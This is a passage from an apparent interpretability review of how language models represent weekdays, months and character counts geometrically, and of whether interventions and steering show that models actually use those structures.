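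Steering had a larger effect when the concept was already relevant to the text. In texts about a special case, adding the vector for the general structure raised the frequency of its name from 0.51 to 0.73 per 100 words in the smaller model. Sofroniew and colleagues' emotion vectors had large effects at a strength of only 0.05, although they used a different model and measured different behavior. Emotional tone can affect almost any sentence, but few sentences could naturally mention an abelian group, so the weak steering may be due more to the subject matter than to how well the vectors represent it.

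### What a successful baseline means

When word counts alone reproduce a pattern, finding that pattern in a language model is not evidence of anything beyond the counts. If GloVe puts the months on a circle, a circle in a language model is no reason to think the model understands months better than GloVe does. Barenholtz draws this conclusion about probes but explicitly doesn't claim that language models lack a model of the world.

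The rule doesn't justify concluding that the model has learned only the counts. Texts about groups and rings share vocabulary because the subjects are related, so removing what word statistics predict also removes anything the model has learned about that relation that correlates with the vocabulary. If nothing is left, the test provides no separate evidence about what the model has learned.

The phrase "text statistics" can also be too broad. Everything a model learns from text alone comes from some statistic of the text, including facts that depend on word order or on arguments several pages long. The baselines here test much simpler statistics, mostly which words appear near each other. Even a result that only a full language model can reproduce would come from text.

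The other response is that learning these statistics is how a model acquires a concept. Karkada and colleagues lean toward this view when they write that language models "develop a form of perceptual grounding" from text, for instance by arranging colors in a wheel. The best argument for it is that the months keep their order without any direct information about pairs of months, because "December" appears with "skiing" and "August" with "beach". These words appear together because the world has seasons, and much of what people know about December consists of such associations.

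But the table of counts contains the same circle, and hardly anyone would say that a table has the concept of a month. The counts also mix facts about the world with facts about writers, such as British spelling and Wikipedia's interest in the world wars, and a probe can use both. To claim that a model has acquired a concept, we therefore need evidence that the model uses the information appropriately, for example to work out which month comes five months after November.

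The two responses are compatible, since one concerns what a pattern proves and the other how the model came to have it. A circle of months justifies saying that a model's vectors encode the order of the calendar, and GloVe's vectors encode it too. Showing that a model has learned more than word co-occurrence requires a case where vocabulary and fact disagree, such as one in Gangloff's study. Texts about S₃ scored higher on the concept vector for "abelian group" than texts about the integers did, although the integers are abelian and S₃ isn't. Yet in the larger model, the probe got every comparison between S₃ and the integers right.

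## Interventions that test whether a model uses the geometry

Measurements of a layer's activations cannot by themselves show that a model uses a circle found in them. A table of word counts contains a circle of months that nothing uses to answer questions, and a language model could contain an equally good circle without using it. If the months lay on a circle in one plane of a layer's activations, we could change the weights of the later layers so that they no longer depended on that plane. The circle could then no longer affect the output, but the activations at that layer would be the same as before, so every cosine, probe and plot would give the same result.

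### Newman's objection

In 1928 the mathematician Max Newman raised a related problem for Bertrand Russell's view that we know only the structure of the physical world. As *Structural Similarities Between Language Models and Neural Response Measurements* (2023) summarizes it, Newman's point is that merely asserting that some relation gives two things the same structure is trivial. We can give any large enough set any structure if we are free to choose the relation. For example, we can label the vectors of any seven nouns Monday to Sunday in any order, and call two vectors "adjacent" if their labels are neighboring days. The vectors then have the structure of the week.

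The usual reply is to fix the relation in advance. If "adjacent" means "next to each other around a circle in this plane", the points for the seven days of the week can have 360 different orders, ignoring direction, and only one matches the calendar. This makes a match informative, but less so if the researcher also chooses the plane. Five principal components give ten pairs of axes per layer, so there are 320 plots to choose from in a model with 32 layers.

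Fixing the relation answers Newman's objection, but it doesn't show that the model uses the geometry. Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, reviews a further requirement from philosophers such as Nicholas Shea: a structure represents something when the system exploits the match in a way that explains its success at a task. Lee and Calder's version requires that the system perform some task, that the outcome depend on a component that resembles the things the task is about, and that success depend on how close the resemblance is. The standard example is a rat's place cells, each of which is active in one location. Cells for neighboring places tend to be active together, and in some models of navigation, the rat uses these links between cells to find the shortest route.

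Lee and Calder's last condition is the hardest to test. An experimenter has to change the resemblance and see whether performance changes with it.

### Moving a model around the calendar

In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) gave three models questions such as "Two days from Monday is" and counted the correct answers.

| Model | Weekdays (of 49) | Months (of 144) |
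|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 29 | 143 |
| Mistral 7B | 31 | 125 |
| GPT-2 | 8 | 10 |
| Expected from guessing | 7 | 12 |

GPT-2 also has circular representations of days and months, but it did no better than guessing at arithmetic with them, so having these representations isn't enough to do the arithmetic.

To test whether the two larger models used their circles, the researchers reduced the activations at the day's token to five principal components and fitted a linear map from those components to a circle. They then moved the activation from, say, Monday's point on the circle to Thursday's, and replaced everything outside the circle's plane with its average over all the questions. Without this replacement, a model could recover the original answer from a second copy of the day stored elsewhere.

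In early layers, this edit changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole activation with one from a Thursday question. The edit usually worked better than replacing all five components and leaving the rest alone. Engels and colleagues also moved the activation to points inside and outside the circle, and found that Mistral's answer depended on the point's angle.

A fitted circle could be an artifact of the fitting, so the researchers repeated the test with a plane found by clustering SAE features. They scored each edit as the original answer's score minus the new answer's, so a negative number means the edit worked. At layer 8 of Mistral, the fitted circle averaged −2.58 and the SAE plane −2.01. When they applied both to layer 6 without refitting, the fitted circle no longer worked (0.03), while the SAE plane still averaged −2.32. The SAE plane seems to depend less on the details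 of a single layer.

These results show that the plane contains the information about the day that the models use, but not that the order of the days around the circle matters. A model could identify each day by its position in the plane, then look up the answer in a memorized table. Moving the activation from Monday's point to Thursday's would change that model's answer in the same way even if the seven points were scattered at random.

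### Addition without the circle

A model could find the month six months after August in two obvious ways. It could rotate around the circle of months, starting from August at 240 degrees. Six months is another 180 degrees, which gives 420, the same as 60 degrees, or February. Or it could add 6 and 8 to get 14, then work out that the fourteenth month is February. The two methods give the same answers but different intermediate results, because 9 and 21 are different sums but the same point on the circle, September.

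In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) used this difference to find out which method Llama-3.1-8B uses. They trained a search procedure to find the directions that carry the month, the number of months and the answer, and found that the model combines the first two in layer 18, at the last token of the question. They then copied the contents of those directions from one question to another.

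- Copying from "6+8=" into a question about months made the model answer "February". This worked about as often as the model answers such questions correctly by itself.
- Copying from "six months after August" into an addition question made it answer 14, or oddly 114, in over 60% of cases. It never answered with a month.
- Copying from questions whose sums were 9 and 21 produced different numbers, although both mean September.

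So this model adds ordinary numbers, then converts the sum to a month. The addition is often right even when the conversion fails. When the model got a month question wrong, such as twenty months after October, the copied state still gave the right sum (here 30) in 63% of cases.

The circle's location is consistent with this. A probe could find the circle of input months at the month's token in every layer, but it could not reliably find a circle of answers at the last token until layers 22 to 25, well after the addition. Most of the addition at layer 18 comes from 28 neurons, 0.2% of those in that part of the layer. Zeroing them lowered accuracy on plain sums from 95% to 24%, while zeroing all the others lowered it only to 86%.

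The 28 neurons use circles with periods such as 2, 5 and 10, which suit decimal numbers. The period-2 neurons, for instance, track whether the sum is odd or even. The model therefore does compute with a geometry, but it is different from the one people had plotted.

Feucht and colleagues studied a single model and caution that others may work differently, so their result doesn't refute the earlier one for Mistral. The two results are also compatible. A model can use the circle at the month's token to identify which month the question is about, so changing the circle will change the answer even if the model then converts the month to a number.

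### Counting the characters in a line

Stronger evidence that a model uses the geometry comes from line breaking in fixed-width text. To predict a line break, a model has to track how many characters the current line contains, even though its input is only tokens. It then has to compare that count with the width of earlier lines and check whether the next word fits. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026; first published online in October 2025) traces how Claude 3.5 Haiku does this.

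"When Models Manipulate Manifolds" tests whether a model uses its representation of the number of characters so far in a line. The model's average activations for each count from 1 to 150 form a twisting curve, and six dimensions contain 95% of the curve's variance. Removing the curve's main directions made the model's predictions much worse, but only where the next token was a line break. For comparison, the paper also removed the same number of random directions. A second experiment edited the count in a prompt where the line had 42 characters and the next word was "aluminum". It subtracted the average activation for 42 and added the average for another count. Making this edit only within the six dimensions was enough to change whether the model broke the line.

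Like the calendar edits, this shows that the model uses the information. The evidence that it uses the *arrangement* comes from the weights of an attention head that compares the current count with the width of the previous line. Before the head applies its query and key matrices, each count is most similar to the line width equal to it, with a cosine of only about 0.25. Afterwards, each count aligns almost perfectly with a slightly larger width, so the head attends to the previous line break when the current line is nearly full. Another head in the same layer showed almost none of this pattern.

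The head uses one pair of matrices to match each count to a line width a few characters larger. The same pair works for every line width only because the counts lie in order along the curve, which a lookup table wouldn't require. If the 150 counts were scattered over six dimensions, no single linear map could match them all.

The first head responds about the same with 5 characters left as with 17, so the model has to combine several heads with different offsets. Later, it represents the number of characters left and the length of the next word in nearly perpendicular directions, so a flat boundary separates the words that fit from those that don't. That boundary, fitted to averages, predicted real line breaks with an area under the ROC curve of 0.91, where 0.5 is chance.

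Removing a structure doesn't always have such a clear effect. *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026) reports that zeroing a helix of character counts at layer 5 had little effect within the normal range of line widths, but caused larger errors as lines got wider. A small effect can mean that the model doesn't use the structure, or that it gets the same information elsewhere. Engels and colleagues avoided this ambiguity by averaging out everything except the structure they were testing.

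### Steering along a curve

Ordinary steering moves activations in a straight line, which leaves the curve if a concept lies on one. For two points θ degrees apart on a circle, the midpoint of the straight line between them is cos(θ/2) of the radius from the center. If the days of the week are evenly spaced on a circle, Monday and Thursday are three-sevenths of a circle apart, or 154 degrees. The midpoint between them is then 0.22 of the radius from the center, where the signal for any particular day is weak.

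Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, compared moving a model's activations along straight and curved paths. They averaged the layer 28 activations of Llama 3.1 8B over all questions with the same answer and drew a smooth curve through the averages in order. They drew a second curve in the same way for the model's normal output probabilities. Then they moved activations from one answer to another in 50 steps, either along the first curve or in a straight line, and measured how far the outputs strayed from the second curve.

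They also ran the test in reverse by choosing a path through normal outputs, searching for activations that would produce it, and checking how closely those activations followed the original curve.

| Concept | Straying of outputs, curved path | Straying, straight path | Fit of the searched path to the curve (R²) | Fit of a straight path (R²) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.34 | 0.93 | 0.77 | 0.42 |
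| Months | 0.36 | 1.09 | 0.75 | 0.32 |
| Letters | 2.42 | 6.95 | 0.78 | 0.23 |
| Ages | 5.21 | 13.49 | 0.47 | 0.24 |

The most likely answer changed to Tuesday, then Wednesday, then Thursday along the curved path from Monday to Thursday, but jumped along the straight path. Wurgaft and colleagues conclude that the geometry of the activations shapes behavior.

Part of the result follows from how the curve was built. It passes through the average activations for Tuesday and Wednesday, and putting those activations into the model should make it answer "Tuesday" and "Wednesday". The straight path doesn't pass through either. A useful control would be a smooth curve through the same seven points in a scrambled order. If that curve kept the outputs almost as close to normal as the original curve does, passing through the points would matter more than the order of the week. The backward test is better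 evidence because the search didn't have to go through those points, though it was limited to 32 of the dimensions used to fit the curve.

Layer 28 is also close to the end of this 32-layer model, where activations translate almost directly into next-token scores. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, repeated the steering at layer 2, which leaves most of the model's layers to process the change. Equal steps around the circle no longer had equal effects. The output barely changed near each weekday but changed quickly between weekdays. They conclude that the circle consists of seven separate states arranged in a ring.

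If the points between Monday and Tuesday mean anything, the obvious candidate is the time of day. Engels and colleagues found that "very early on Monday" moves the activation towards Sunday and "very late" moves it towards Tuesday. Gupta and colleagues found the same shifts, but they were at most 6.3 degrees, while neighboring days are 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases such as "very rainy" caused shifts of similar size. Gupta and colleagues then steered the weekday's activation while the model completed sentences like "The train leaves on Wednesday at around".

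| Change to the activation, all of equal size | Change in the predicted hour |
|---|---|
| Along the circle, up to halfway to the next or previous day | Less than 0.02 hours |
| In a random direction outside the circle | Less than 0.03 hours |
| Outside the circle, towards "early" | 1.8 hours earlier |
| Outside the circle, towards "late" | 1.1 hours later |

So the model does use information about the time of day, but stores it outside the circle. Uncertainty between two days doesn't produce points between the days on the circle either. Prompts such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves" moved the activation towards the center of the circle rather than around it.

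The step-like response is less conclusive. Part of it comes from the scores of the weekday names, and the model may not normally use the regions where small changes have little effect. Weekdays are also discrete, so a continuous concept such as color might behave differently. Wurgaft and colleagues tested one continuous quantity, the position of a car on a hill, in a small network that predicts video of the car. Halfway along a straight path between the representations of two positions, the predicted car was blurred, but along the curve it moved smoothly up the hill. Points on the curve between the averages seem to be meaningful in that network, as expected for position.

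### A rule that replaces the usual shape

All these experiments treat the circle of weekdays as a fixed property of the model. David and Fomin (2026), in *Context is King*, changed it with a sentence telling models that the calendar had a new order, for instance one starting with Wednesday and then Monday, and that the normal order no longer applied. They then compared the distances between the days' average activations with the distances expected from each order.

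In Gemma-31B, the correlation with the new order averaged 0.87 over ten scrambled weeks, and the correlation with the normal order was −0.03. Of the 5,040 ways to order seven days, the new order fitted best. When the prompt described the days as a family tree instead, the circle disappeared and the days separated by their level in the tree. Unrelated nouns such as "apple" and "river" formed the same shapes, although the model had no previous order for them. The effect was much weaker or absent in some smaller models, and in Qwen-9B the days stayed in their normal order.

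To test whether the model uses the geometry, David and Fomin asked it which day comes after a given day, but replaced that day's activation with another day's. The model always gave the day after the substitute, following the new order when the new calendar was in the prompt and the normal order with the normal calendar. When they used a random vector of the same size instead, the model gave the day after the substitute day only one time in seven, the rate expected by chance.

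The substitution shows that the model combines the day's identity with the rule in the prompt, but not whether it uses the new circle. David and Fomin acknowledge that their edit doesn't identify which geometric direction carries the effect. The new arrangement appeared at the end of the prompt, while the day's own token still had the normal one.

Some of their other results suggest that the model makes little use of the new circle. If it could rotate around the circle, three steps should be about as easy as one. But Gemma-31B was always right about one step and right only 57% of the time over one to six steps when it had to answer immediately. When it could go through the order one step at a time, it was always right. On the normal calendar, its immediate answers stayed near perfect at every distance.

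The change of shape is the more important result for reading concepts from geometry, because it means that a plot of weekdays from one set of prompts describes only how the model arranges them under those prompts.

### Steering as evidence

Most studies of concept vectors use ordinary steering and don't edit a circle or a curve. How much a steering result proves depends on what it is compared with, how strong the steering is, and how the researcher found the vector.

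Any large enough change to the activations will affect the output, so researchers often compare the concept vector with a random one of the same length. This test is necessary but can be easy to pass. Suppose a model's activations vary in only 100 of 4,096 dimensions. A random vector of length 1 has on average 100/4,096 of its squared length in those dimensions, so its component there has a length of only about 0.16. Almost any vector built from real texts would have a larger effect. Vectors for other concepts, or vectors built from the same texts with shuffled labels, make a fairer comparison.

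Strength matters because steering can work at one setting and fail at another, as it did with Gangloff's mathematical concepts. If natural activations lie on a curve, there is a simple reason why large steps cause trouble. A step of length s along the tangent of a circle of radius R ends at a distance of

√(R² + s²) − R ≈ s²/(2R)

from the circle, if s is small compared with R. Doubling the strength therefore takes the activation about four times as far off the curve. *Curveball Steering* (2026) found this pattern in artificial data, where straight-line steering fell further behind a curved method as the curvature increased, and moved points further off the surface as the strength increased. Bhalla and colleagues give the same explanation for why steering with a single SAE feature is often brittle.

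An effect that appears only at a very high steering strength may not reflect what the model does normally. Feucht and colleagues had to scale the number circles they found to ten times their natural size to steer with them. They say these features alone may not be enough to override the rest of the computation. They also have evidence from the copied activations and the 28 neurons, so their case doesn't depend on this test. A study with only a steering result should report the effect at every strength it tried, along with the effect of the comparison vectors.

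### Detecting a concept and producing it

The direction that best detects a concept is generally not the one that produces it. Suppose joy adds (1, 0) to an activation and informality adds (1, 1), so a text with joy c and informality t has the activation

h = c(1, 0) + t(1, 1) = (c + t, t).

The direction (1, −1) detects joy perfectly, because its dot product with h is exactly c, the amount of joy. But adding (1, −1) to the activation raises joy by 2 and lowers informality by 1. Adding joy alone requires adding (1, 0), which is a poor detector because its dot product with h is c + t, where t is the amount of informality. A probe can therefore be completely accurate and still change other concepts when its direction is used for steering. A concept vector can also change other concepts, because it includes any other average difference between the texts used to compute it. If the joyful texts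 are also one unit more informal than the neutral ones, the difference between their means is (2, 1), and steering with it adds both joy and informality.

Some measurements on the training texts can predict whether steering will work. In *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun (2025) built steering vectors for 36 behaviors in Llama 2-7B-Chat from pairs of answers that did or didn't show the behavior. Steering was more reliable when the differences within the pairs pointed in similar directions and the two kinds of answers were well separated along the steering vector. Braun suggests that steering fails when a single direction poorly approximates how the model represents the behavior.

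That may be right, but the difference vectors would also point in different directions when the pairs differ in many irrelevant ways, even if the behavior had a single direction. High agreement also doesn't show which difference the pairs have in common. If every honest answer is also more polite, the difference vectors will be consistent and the resulting vector may steer well, but partly by changing politeness.

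Braun also varied the prompts used to build the vectors. Different prompts gave clearly different directions for the same behavior, but the vectors steered about equally well. Successful steering therefore can't show that a vector is the only direction for a concept.

### What a successful intervention leaves open

Even a well-controlled intervention doesn't show that a direction carries only the concept it is named for. Because of superposition, the same direction can also hold parts of many other features, and an edit changes those too. Gurnee and colleagues raise this problem about their own method, but argue that it is less serious for character counts because the model tracks them almost all the time, which leaves less room for other features to share the space. For a rarer concept, researchers would need to measure what else the edit changes, for example by rating the steered text for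 many other properties.

An intervention also doesn't establish what the structure represents. Williams points out that a model may match the world only because both match something else, such as patterns in text. If the match with text explains the model's success, the model may represent facts about words. This question arises for a map of cities, because moving a city on the map would change the model's answers whether the map represents places or facts about words. It doesn't arise for the character-count curve, because that task is about lines of text.

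For most of the circles and curves, no one has yet tested whether success depends on the arrangement, as Lee and Calder require. One test would be to distort the circle while keeping the days easy to tell apart. Suppose the seven days lie on a circle of radius 1, with Monday at 0 degrees, and every vertical coordinate is halved. Tuesday moves from 51 degrees to 32, more than a third of the way to Monday, but each day is still closest in angle to its own original position. A model that adds angles should become more likely to answer questions about Tuesday with the answers for Monday, while a model that only recognizes which day it is should answer as before. Gupta and colleagues found a flat response around each weekday at layer 2, which suggests that Llama-3.1-8B would answer as before.
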